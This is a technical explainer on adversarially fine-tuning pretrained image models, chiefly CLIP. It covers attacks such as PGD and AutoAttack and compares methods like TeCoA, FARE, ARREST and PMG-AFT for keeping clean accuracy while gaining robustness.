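# Preserving Clean Accuracy When Pretrained Vision Models Are Adversarially Fine-Tuned

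## Adversarial fine-tuning and what a pretrained model can lose

Adversarial fine-tuning is a method for making an image-recognition model resistant to manipulated pictures. It begins with a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned general visual features from a large collection of images. A developer then continues the training on pictures with small changes chosen to push the model towards a mistake. The model becomes harder to fool, but it usually also becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures. Much of the research since 2022 has tried to gain the resistance without losing as much of this accuracy.

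Developers start from existing models because robust ones are rare and take a lot of computation to train from scratch. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, observe that nearly all widely used models in public repositories are non-robust. Most come from standard pretraining, which uses only unperturbed images. Fine-tuning these models takes much less computation. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made CLIP's image encoder robust in two passes over the ImageNet photo collection, using about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. Robust pretraining, which includes adversarial examples from the start, takes more computation. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses it for CLIP, arguing that short adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet causes large drops in performance on clean inputs.

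### Adversarial examples and how researchers find them

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a correctly classified one but is classified differently. The name goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible but non-random perturbation of a test image could change a network's prediction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this to the linear nature of the networks. Their explanation is plausible because changes too small to see can add up when a score is a weighted sum of pixel values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 such values. If an attacker moves each one by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

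Closeness needs a number, and that number is the perturbation budget ε. For an original image $x$ and a perturbed image $z$, the usual condition is

$$\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

which limits the largest change to any single pixel value. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 4/255 lets each value move by at most four steps. Schlarmann and colleagues describe perturbations of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and say that a user paying close attention could notice those of 4/255. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack within a stated budget.

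The most common attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their approach. The attacker first computes how the model's loss, its numerical error on the correct label, changes with each pixel value. Every value then moves a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has strayed outside the budget, the attacker clips it back to the edge, and the cycle starts again:

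$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the clipping. PGD increases the loss, so the "descent" in its name refers to the loss with its sign reversed. PGD-10 is PGD with ten rounds. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

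PGD can fail badly in practice. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. When a model gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, the gradient of that loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, even if an adversarial example is nearby.

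AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. One defence for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. FAB did not lower that figure, but Square Attack cut it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together cut it to 18.50%. The defence's developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

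The choice of attack matters just as much for CLIP. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average robust accuracy for the original, undefended model of 17.38% under PGD-10 but 1.74% under AutoAttack, both with a budget of 1/255. Robust accuracies measured with different attacks or budgets are therefore not directly comparable.

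Adversarial training moves the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimization trains the model as usual, but on the attacked images. In practice the two steps alternate, because the attacks must be recomputed each time the weights change. With PGD-10, each weight update takes ten passes through the network to build the attack and one more to train on the result.

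The formula allows a perturbation of zero, so a low adversarial loss implies a low loss on the clean training images. It does not constrain the loss on other kinds of images. The pretrained model enters the formula only as the starting value of $\theta$, so fine-tuning can overwrite anything the model learned in pretraining that the fine-tuning data does not cover.

### CLIP's zero-shot rule

CLIP illustrates that danger because its value lies in tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, each of which outputs a vector called an embedding. Training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its own text, and lowers it for mismatched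 pairs. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

To classify an image, the user writes a prompt $t_k$ such as "A photo of a dog." for every candidate class and picks the class whose text embedding points most nearly in the image's direction:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big).$$

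CLIP can classify images into a new set of classes using new text, without further training. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" to describe evaluation on unseen datasets, whether or not the object categories are new. In work on adversarial fine-tuning, zero-shot accuracy similarly means accuracy on a dataset the model was not fine-tuned on.

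This example uses invented numbers to show that a small change can alter the model's answer. Its embeddings all have length 1 and two dimensions, whereas real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

| Image embedding | cat (1, 0) | dog (0.8, 0.6) | truck (−0.6, 0.8) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift: (0.960, 0.280) | 0.960 | 0.936 | −0.352 | cat |
| After the shift: (0.936, 0.352) | 0.936 | 0.960 | −0.280 | dog |

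The embedding has moved by less than 0.08, but the model's prediction has changed from cat to dog. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned factor of at most 100 before converting them to probabilities. With a factor of 100, the prediction changes from about 92% cat to about 92% dog.

An attacker can cause this shift by changing the pixels, but fine-tuning can also cause it by changing the encoder. In that case, the model misclassifies the cat photograph even though no attacker has altered it, and errors like this reduce its clean accuracy.

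### What the loss is measured against

Papers on adversarial fine-tuning pursue two different aims, and the word "loss" changes its meaning between them.

In the general-encoder setting, the fine-tuned model must stay useful on data that the fine-tuning did not cover. Mao and colleagues (2022) posed this problem for CLIP in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* and tested their solution on ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. The encoder may also be part of a large vision-language model such as LLaVA, in which a language model receives images through CLIP's encoder. In this setting, the loss in clean accuracy on a dataset is the original model's clean accuracy minus the fine-tuned model's.

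In the single-dataset setting, a developer adapts a pretrained backbone to one classification task, such as identifying aircraft types or bird species. The developer adds a new output layer (the head) with random weights, trains on labelled images from one dataset and tests on held-out images from the same source. Ngnawé and colleagues use the same backbone fine-tuned without attacks as the baseline, because the original model has no trained head and so can't classify these images. They call a substantial shortfall from this baseline "suboptimal transfer". In extreme cases, it leaves clean accuracy below 5%.

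The type of model does not settle which setting applies, since two of the six backbones that Ngnawé and colleagues adapted are CLIP image encoders. The same model can also look quite different by the two measures. When Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet labels with a budget of 2/255, its clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, while its average over 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%. That is a heavy loss for a general encoder. Someone who wanted only an ImageNet classifier would see a gain over the original, but would need to compare it with a CLIP fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images to find out whether training on attacked images had lowered its accuracy. Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of over 8% in clean accuracy on unseen datasets for all three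 text-guided methods in its comparison.

The choice of baseline also changes how much of the lost accuracy is attributed to adversarial fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on clean images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowered its average accuracy on other datasets, and that adversarial fine-tuning lowered it further. Comparing the adversarially fine-tuned model with the original combines these two losses, so isolating the effect of the attacks requires a comparison with a model fine-tuned on clean images.

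### Drift in weights, embeddings and probabilities

A loss shows up in accuracy only once the model's answers have changed. Most remedies act earlier, on a measure of how far the model has drifted from its pretrained state. Researchers measure this drift in three places.

Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning is the most direct way to measure how it has changed. Wang and colleagues tracked the distance between CLIP's original and fine-tuned weights during training and found that adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights further than clean fine-tuning did. They read this as a sign of overfitting, which is reasonable, but weight distance is a loose proxy for lost ability. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the weights but none of the outputs. Interpolation limits weight drift by averaging the original and fine-tuned weights,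 while parameter regularization constrains the distance between them during training.

Embedding drift is the distance $\|\phi(x) - \phi_0(x)\|_2$ between the fine-tuned encoder's and the original encoder's embeddings of the same clean image $x$. Drift can change an embedding's direction or length, but CLIP's zero-shot rule depends only on direction. Doubling the vector (0.960, 0.280) in the table to (1.920, 0.560) would not change any of the three similarities. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that vision-language models such as LLaVA use the embedding with its length intact, so an encoder could keep its zero-shot accuracy and still damage a system built on it. Their method, FARE, trains the encoder to place a perturbed image close to the original model's embedding of the clean image.

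Drift in output probabilities depends on the list of classes. If the list had only "cat" and "truck", the shift in the table would hardly change the probabilities, since both embeddings are far from "truck". Adding "dog" would make the change visible. Schlarmann and colleagues raise the same objection to fine-tuning against ImageNet's fixed class names, because that training doesn't account for other texts.

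The usual measure of this drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same classes,

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

Suppose the original model gives an image 90% for cat and 10% for dog, and the fine-tuned model gives it 60% and 40%. With $P$ as the fine-tuned model, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Both models still answer "cat", so accuracy is the same even though the distributions differ. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, and swapping the two models here gives about 0.23. PMG-AFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds to the training loss this divergence between the fine-tuned model and a frozen copy of the original.

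No remedy can aim for zero drift on every input, because the original model gives wrong answers on adversarial images and a robust model has to depart from them. In the single-dataset setting, the backbone must also change to learn the new task, so the remedies there control how it changes. Ngnawé and colleagues describe four. TWINS runs two networks that share weights but keep separate activation statistics for the pretraining data and the new dataset. RoLI trains the new head on adversarial examples before the backbone changes. AutoLoRa optimizes the clean objective through a small added branch and the adversarial objective through the main network. These three methods rely on robust pretraining. Epsilon-Scheduling, which Ngnawé and colleagues designed for backbones without it, starts with a perturbation budget of zero and raises it to the target during training.

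## Fine-tuning CLIP on class labels (TeCoA)

Most later work on robust CLIP models starts from TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022, presented at ICLR 2023). They wanted robustness that carries over to new tasks, so that CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images from one dataset would also resist attacks on other datasets, including ones with classes it had not seen in fine-tuning. This was more pressing because other systems use CLIP. In *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, Mao and Yang (2023) call CLIP a single point of failure, because attacks that break it also fool the multimodal language models built on it.

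### The training objective

TeCoA trains the image encoder and leaves the text encoder frozen. The developer computes a text embedding for each training class from a prompt, as in zero-shot classification.

Let $s_k$ be the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the text embedding of class $k$. For an image with label $y$ and a list of $K$ classes, Schlarmann and colleagues define the loss as the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability $p_y$:

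$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log p_y, \qquad p_y = \frac{\exp(s_y)}{\exp(s_1) + \dots + \exp(s_K)}.$$

TeCoA uses this loss in the min-max problem of adversarial training. The notation omits the factor by which CLIP multiplies its similarities. With a factor of 100, the shift in the earlier example raises the cat photograph's loss from about 0.09 to 2.49. Training lowers the loss by turning the perturbed image's embedding towards the text embedding for "cat" and away from those of the other classes.

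This is the standard cross-entropy loss for a classifier whose output layer consists of text embeddings. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the output layer stays fixed. If the developer added a new layer with random weights and trained it together with the encoder, the image embeddings would adapt to that layer and could stop matching CLIP's text embeddings. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for vision-language models, says standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks this match. After TeCoA, a user can still classify a new dataset by writing new prompts.

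Mao and colleagues reported that average robust accuracy rose by 31 points over the original CLIP, across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. Fine-tuning the encoder also worked better than learning a visual prompt when the loss included text. But the perturbations were small. The original recipe used a budget of 1/255, two PGD steps and ten passes through the training data, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objected that TeCoA had been effective only against "extremely tiny adversarial noise". Later tests by Schlarmann and colleagues support this objection. Across 13 zero-shot datasets, the released model's robust accuracy averaged 38.2% at 1/255 but only 9.8% at 4/255.

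### The cost on other datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues also used TeCoA to train ViT-L/14, the CLIP image encoder in LLaVA, on ImageNet with larger budgets, using PGD-10 and two passes through the data. TeCoA raised the encoder's average robust accuracy at 2/255 on the 13 other datasets from 0.0% to 43.6%. The table gives clean accuracy in percent for the original encoder and for TeCoA trained with each budget.

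| Test dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (used for training) | 74.9 | 80.2 | 75.2 |
| Average of 13 other datasets | 73.1 | 60.0 | 54.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 26.1 | 22.5 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 77.9 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
| Flowers (flower species) | 79.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | 95.2 | 87.5 | 79.6 |
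| STL-10 (everyday objects, animals) | 99.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 59.6 | 58.4 | 54.2 |

The average loss of 13.1 points at 2/255 is spread very unevenly across the datasets. EuroSAT, Cars and Flowers account for more than half of it, while ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of ImageNet classes, loses only 1.2 points. The average also includes PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. The original CLIP scores 52.0% on PCAM, which is close to guessing, so fine-tuning could hardly lower its accuracy.

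Training at 4/255 instead of 2/255 lowers average clean accuracy by another 5.8 points. It raises average robust accuracy against 4/255 attacks from 27.0% to 31.9%, but slightly lowers it against 2/255 attacks, from 43.6% to 42.3%. Training at 2/255 is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects only the weaker attacks.

Some of the clean accuracy lost in the original work was due to the training settings. The released TeCoA model, which uses the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, had a clean accuracy of 54.6% on ImageNet, against 62.2% for the original CLIP, even though it was fine-tuned on ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the same encoder at 1/255 with ten attack steps, two passes through the data and a different optimizer. Both recipes use 20 attack steps per image over the whole of training. The retrained model reached 70.3% on ImageNet. Its average clean accuracy on the 13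 other datasets was 53.1%, compared with 50.3% for the released model and 64.1% for the original CLIP. The better settings recovered 2.8 of the 13.8 points lost on those datasets, with no loss of robust accuracy there at 1/255.

TeCoA baselines therefore differ between papers. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* uses the newer settings, while *AGFT* (2026) uses the official ones. This difference alone can make a new method's advantage over TeCoA look larger or smaller.

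### Separating the attacks from the fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of the attacks from the effect of training on one labelled dataset. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, once with clean images and once with TeCoA at 1/255. They then measured clean accuracy on 16 datasets, including TinyImageNet itself.

| Test dataset | Original CLIP | Clean fine-tuning | TeCoA |
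|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 datasets | 59.98 | 54.76 | 46.99 |
| TinyImageNet (used for training) | 56.03 | 58.59 | 48.83 |
| Stanford Cars | 55.27 | 37.10 | 37.89 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 55.25 | 46.61 | 47.01 |
| EuroSAT | 50.84 | 38.60 | 18.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.52 | 88.67 | 66.79 |

TeCoA loses 13 points of clean accuracy on average. Fine-tuning on clean images alone loses about 5 of these points, and adding the attacks loses about 8 more. Without TinyImageNet in the average, the two losses are 5.7 and 7.6 points.

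Individual datasets differ greatly from this split. On Cars and SUN397, clean fine-tuning causes the whole loss. On CIFAR-10, clean fine-tuning barely changes accuracy, but adding attacks lowers it by 22 points. A method that addresses only one of these sources of loss could therefore work very well on some datasets and help very little on others.

The share of the accuracy loss that comes from clean fine-tuning also depends on the training data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 instead, average accuracy fell from 59.98% to 57.15% with clean images and to 55.95% with TeCoA, so clean fine-tuning accounted for 2.8 of the 4.0 lost points. The same undefended CLIP model scores 50.84% on EuroSAT in the TinyImageNet experiment and 45.31% in the CIFAR-100 experiment, so a gap of a few points on one dataset may come from the evaluation.

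Schlarmann and colleagues found that larger budgets increased the average loss of clean accuracy when they trained on ImageNet, but Wang and colleagues did not find this when they trained on TinyImageNet. Their models' average clean accuracy was 46.99% after training at 1/255 and 49.83% after training at 4/255, although accuracy on TinyImageNet itself fell from 48.83% to 40.82%. The model trained at 4/255 had a robust accuracy of only 1.75% on TinyImageNet at that budget. It may have kept more of CLIP's ability because it had learned so little robustness.

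The larger average loss under attack fits the greater weight drift that Wang and colleagues found in adversarial fine-tuning. They argue that adversarial examples often lie far outside the distribution of clean images, so the encoder must change more to classify them. This plausibly explains the average loss, but drift measured as a single distance for the whole network cannot explain why the attacks lowered accuracy by 22 points on CIFAR-10 and not at all on Cars.

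### Distortions that the loss allows

Schlarmann and colleagues attribute the damage to the TeCoA loss's fixed list of class texts and its use of cosine similarity.

The loss compares each image only with the texts of the training classes. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so their text embeddings span at most 200 of the 512 dimensions in ViT-B/32's embedding space. At least 312 dimensions are therefore orthogonal to every class text. Moving an image embedding within those dimensions changes its similarities to all 200 texts by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. But the text for a new class can point partly into those dimensions, so the same movement can change the model's prediction on another dataset.

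ImageNet's 1,000 class texts constrain the embeddings more tightly, but the loss still rewards a high probability for the correct class without requiring any similarity to keep its original value. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* that aligning images with fixed text embeddings sacrifices both clean performance and robustness.

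FARE offers a partial test of this explanation, because it trains on the same ImageNet photos without labels or texts, though it also replaces the training target with the original model's embeddings. At 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 70.5% with FARE and 50.1% with TeCoA on Cars, and 70.6% and 51.8% on Flowers. The fixed class texts may well explain TeCoA's lower scores, especially as clean fine-tuning on class labels was enough to damage Cars accuracy in the TinyImageNet experiment. On EuroSAT, however, removing the class texts did not help: FARE scored 25.4% and TeCoA 26.1%, both far below the original model's 62.6%. A likelier cause there is that ImageNet consists mostly of ordinary photographs, so little in either method's training would preserve what CLIP had learned about satellite images.

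Cosine similarity creates a different problem because it ignores the length of an embedding. The gradient with respect to the embedding has no component along the embedding itself, so training doesn't correct changes in length that weight updates cause. A language model trained on embeddings of a certain length may then receive inputs unlike any in its training data.

LLaVA got worse with TeCoA encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues swapped them in without retraining the rest of the system. They then had LLaVA caption unperturbed photographs from the COCO dataset and scored the captions by their agreement with human ones. The score fell from 115.5 with the original encoder to 98.4 with TeCoA at 2/255 and 88.3 at 4/255. LLaVA's answers to yes-or-no questions about which objects appear in a picture also became less reliable.

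Fine-tuning with TeCoA at 2/255 moved CLIP's embeddings of clean ImageNet images considerably, to a mean squared distance of 236.9 from the original embeddings. For comparison, an attack at 4/255 moved the original encoder's embeddings by 903.8. TeCoA still classified ImageNet better than the original encoder did, so this much movement need not hurt zero-shot classification on the training classes.

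It is still unclear how much of LLaVA's decline comes from changes in length. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest that retraining the layer between the image encoder and the language model could correct the length problem, but they did not retrain it in their experiments, so the scores reflect changes in both length and direction. LLaVA also uses the encoder's second-to-last layer, which has separate outputs for each image patch, whereas TeCoA's loss uses one final embedding for the whole image. The loss therefore does not directly constrain the length or direction of the patch outputs.

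### Whether the loss is overfitting

Wang and colleagues call the decline in clean accuracy "overfitting", and *AGFT* still describes their method, PMG-AFT, as a way to alleviate it. Overfitting usually means that a model fits its training examples much better than new examples from the same source. The standard test compares accuracy on the training images with accuracy on held-out images from the same dataset. Wang and colleagues instead argue mainly from accuracy on other datasets and from how the weights move.

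The word describes part of the pattern if it means specialization. Clean fine-tuning on TinyImageNet raised accuracy there by 2.6 points and lowered the average elsewhere. TeCoA trained on ImageNet at 2/255 with the newer settings had the same effects on a larger scale. The word fits the other results less well, because those models lost clean accuracy even on the dataset they were trained on. TeCoA on TinyImageNet lost 7.2 points on held-out TinyImageNet images, and the released model lost 7.6 points on ImageNet. Both models gained robustness, which carried over to datasets outside the training data.

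Dataset size gives no clear support either. Wang and colleagues point out that TeCoA's average robust accuracy was lower after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 (21.35%) than on TinyImageNet (26.96%), and conclude that overfitting is more likely on smaller datasets. But clean accuracy fell less with the smaller dataset, by an average of 4.0 points after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and 13.0 after TinyImageNet.

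Most of the loss would be better described as forgetting than as overfitting. The standard remedies for overfitting are more training images and shorter training, but Schlarmann and colleagues' TeCoA encoder still lost 13.1 points on other datasets after only two passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images. If the encoder is forgetting, the training objective needs a term that preserves what it learned earlier. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes FARE and PMG-AFT as attempts to preserve the match between images and texts that CLIP learned in pretraining.

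## Learning from a frozen copy of the clean model (ARREST and PMG-AFT)

Fine-tuning might erase some of what a pretrained model has learned. To help preserve it, a developer can copy the model before fine-tuning starts, freeze the copy's weights and penalize the model being trained whenever it departs from what the copy computes. Researchers call this knowledge distillation. They first used it to compress a large network into a small one, but here both networks are the same size.

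The frozen copy is not robust, so a method must specify which images to give it and which of its outputs the new model should match.

### ARREST on ordinary classifiers

*Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARREST, a method for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ARREST pretrains and fine-tunes on the same dataset, so the only ability it risks losing is accuracy on clean CIFAR images. The main network, WideResNet-34-10, reached 95.37% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after standard training but only 87.14% after adversarial training from scratch. Suzuki and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference between the distributions of clean and attacked images, which causes a network trained only on attacked images to learn features that work poorly on clean ones.

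Guidance from a clean network predates ARREST and PMG-AFT. In *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a robust network so that its logits on an attacked image resembled a clean network's logits on the original image. Logits are the class scores before they are converted to probabilities. Cui and colleagues argued that the robust network would inherit the clean network's boundaries between classes.

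ARREST starts the robust network from the clean network's weights and compares the two networks one layer earlier. Let $h(x)$ be the new network's representation of an image, taken from the layer before the classifier, and $h_0(x)$ the frozen network's. For an image with label $y$ and perturbation $\delta$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x+\delta) + \lambda\, d\big(h(x+\delta),\, h_0(x)\big), \qquad d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|u\cdot v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

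The first term is the usual loss on the attacked image. The second, with a weight $\lambda$ of 50, pulls the new network's representation of the attacked image towards the frozen network's representation of the clean one. The frozen network never receives an attacked image, so its lack of robustness cannot affect the target.

ARREST also changes the training images, using a rule called noisy replay. For each clean image, the algorithm measures the angle between the two networks' representations. If the angle is at most 30 degrees, the network trains on an attacked version of the image. Otherwise, the algorithm replaces the attack with uniform random noise within the same budget. Because this noise isn't designed to cause a mistake, the network briefly returns to something like its original task. Raising the threshold increases robustness but reduces clean accuracy. Suzuki and colleagues used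 replay only in the first ten of the 20 fine-tuning epochs (passes through the training data) to limit the loss of robustness.

They also tried replaying the clean image without noise. Clean accuracy stayed high, but robustness did not improve at all during fine-tuning. They argue that alternating between two very different kinds of image makes training too hard, whereas noisy images are slightly closer to attacked ones.

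The table shows what each part contributes on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 8/255, and the last column gives the average cosine similarity between the new network's and the clean network's representations of clean test images.

| Training | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.37 | 0 | – |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 87.14 | 44.04 | 0.255 |
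| Adversarial fine-tuning only | 87.54 | 48.74 | 0.753 |
| With representation penalty | 88.52 | 50.20 | 0.894 |
| With noisy replay | 88.94 | 48.63 | 0.764 |
| ARREST (both) | 90.24 | 50.20 | 0.901 |

Starting from the clean network's weights raises robust accuracy by 4.7 points but clean accuracy by only 0.4. On the smaller ResNet-18, it lowers clean accuracy from 84.71% to 84.08%. Most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the penalty and the replay. Adversarial training from scratch lowers clean accuracy by 8.2 points; ARREST recovers 3.1 of these and is also more robust.

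Suzuki and colleagues conclude that preserving the clean network's representations improves clean accuracy. The similarity column only partly supports this. Replay raises clean accuracy more than the penalty does, although it hardly changes the similarity. The low similarity for training from scratch is weak evidence, because a network that starts from random weights arranges its features in a different order, so its similarity to the clean network would be low even if its features were just as useful.

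ARREST mainly trades some robust accuracy for clean accuracy relative to the method of Cui and colleagues. In the comparison by Suzuki and colleagues, that method reached 88.22% clean and 52.18% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ARREST's clean accuracy was two points higher and its robust accuracy two points lower. On CIFAR-100, ARREST had higher clean accuracy (73.05% against 70.25%) but lower robust accuracy (24.32% against 26.73%). A developer who cares more about ordinary images would choose ARREST, but there is little evidence that it improves the trade-off itself.

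### The three terms of PMG-AFT

For CLIP, Wang and colleagues designed PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning) to preserve accuracy on datasets that the fine-tuning does not cover. It keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two penalties. Write $x'$ for the attacked version of image $x$, $p$ for the class probabilities of the model in training and $p_0$ for those of the frozen CLIP. Then

$$L = -\log p_y(x') + \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p_0(x')\big) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big).$$

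The first term is TeCoA's loss. The frozen-model term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes differences between the new model's and the frozen CLIP's outputs on the attacked image. The consistency term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes differences between the new model's outputs on the attacked and clean images. Both weights are 1.

The model in training therefore receives both the clean and attacked versions of each image, while the frozen CLIP receives only the attacked version. In ARREST, by contrast, the frozen network receives only clean images. No term in PMG-AFT's loss compares the two models on clean images or rewards predicting the correct labels for them.

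### Why a fooled model's predictions can help

The frozen CLIP is not robust. When Wang and colleagues attacked it directly with PGD-10 at 1/255, it classified only 0.39% of TinyImageNet images correctly. One might therefore expect a penalty for disagreeing with it to undo the robustness training.

The attacks need not fool the frozen copy, partly because PMG-AFT builds them against the model being trained. At the first step the two models are identical, so an attack fools both. As the trained model's weights change, the attacks adapt to it and become less effective against the frozen copy. Attacks often transfer between related networks, so the frozen CLIP will still make mistakes, but probably fewer than under an attack aimed at it.

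The frozen model's probabilities can also be useful when its top answer is wrong. Suppose an attack makes the frozen model give the correct class a probability of only 10%. TeCoA's loss alone would push the new model towards 100%. The sum of that loss and the frozen-model term is lowest at about 48%, with the other 52% divided among the remaining classes in the same proportions as in the frozen model. If the frozen model gives the correct class 90%, the sum is lowest at about 96%. The label corrects much of the frozen model's mistake, while the frozen-model term preserves its ranking of the other classes. For a photograph of a cat, that ranking might put "dog" far above "truck". Labels alone do not contain this information, and it may be what helps CLIP with classes outside the fine-tuning data.

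An attack can distort the ranking too, and the frozen-model term does not favor robust models, since a model identical to the frozen CLIP would reduce it to zero. Wang and colleagues' ablation, which adds one term at a time, shows both the benefit and the drawback. All figures are averages over 16 datasets under PGD-10 at 1/255. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, roughly the share of correct answers that survive the attack.

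| Loss | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Robust ÷ clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 46.99 | 26.96 | 57.4 |
| With frozen-model term | 58.28 | 28.44 | 48.8 |
| With both added terms | 55.72 | 32.04 | 57.5 |

The frozen-model term recovers 11.3 of the 13 points of clean accuracy that TeCoA loses. Robust accuracy rises by only 1.5 points, and a smaller share of the correct answers stays correct under attack. This drop is expected, because the new model is trained to match a model that is itself vulnerable to attack.

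The consistency term brings the share back to TeCoA's level. It raises robust accuracy by 3.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points. The drop makes sense because the new model can satisfy this term by changing its predictions on clean images as well as on attacked ones. Someone who mainly wants to keep clean accuracy would do better to lower $\beta$ or leave the term out.

### Results on TinyImageNet

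In the main experiment, the full method reached an average clean accuracy of 55.71% and a robust accuracy of 31.95%, 8.7 and 5.0 points above TeCoA. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than the 54.76% reached by fine-tuning on clean images alone. So the frozen model offsets part of the clean accuracy lost from training on one labelled dataset, as well as the clean accuracy lost from the attacks.

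Results on single datasets confirm this. On Stanford Cars, where clean fine-tuning caused the whole loss, PMG-AFT scores 48.24%, about 11 points above clean fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, where the attacks caused nearly all of the loss, it scores 83.98% and recovers 17 of the 22 points. On EuroSAT it scores 35.28%, far above TeCoA's 18.88% but well below the original model's 50.84%. The published clean accuracies for PCAM, the tissue images, are unusable because they repeat the Cars values to the second decimal for both TeCoA and PMG-AFT. The reported averages imply about 54% for TeCoA and 58% for PMG-AFT.

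PMG-AFT does worse than TeCoA on TinyImageNet, the fine-tuning dataset, with clean accuracy of 46.87% against 48.83% and robust accuracy of 14.84% against 19.33%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that PMG-AFT overfits less. But a developer who cares only about performance on that dataset has no reason to use PMG-AFT.

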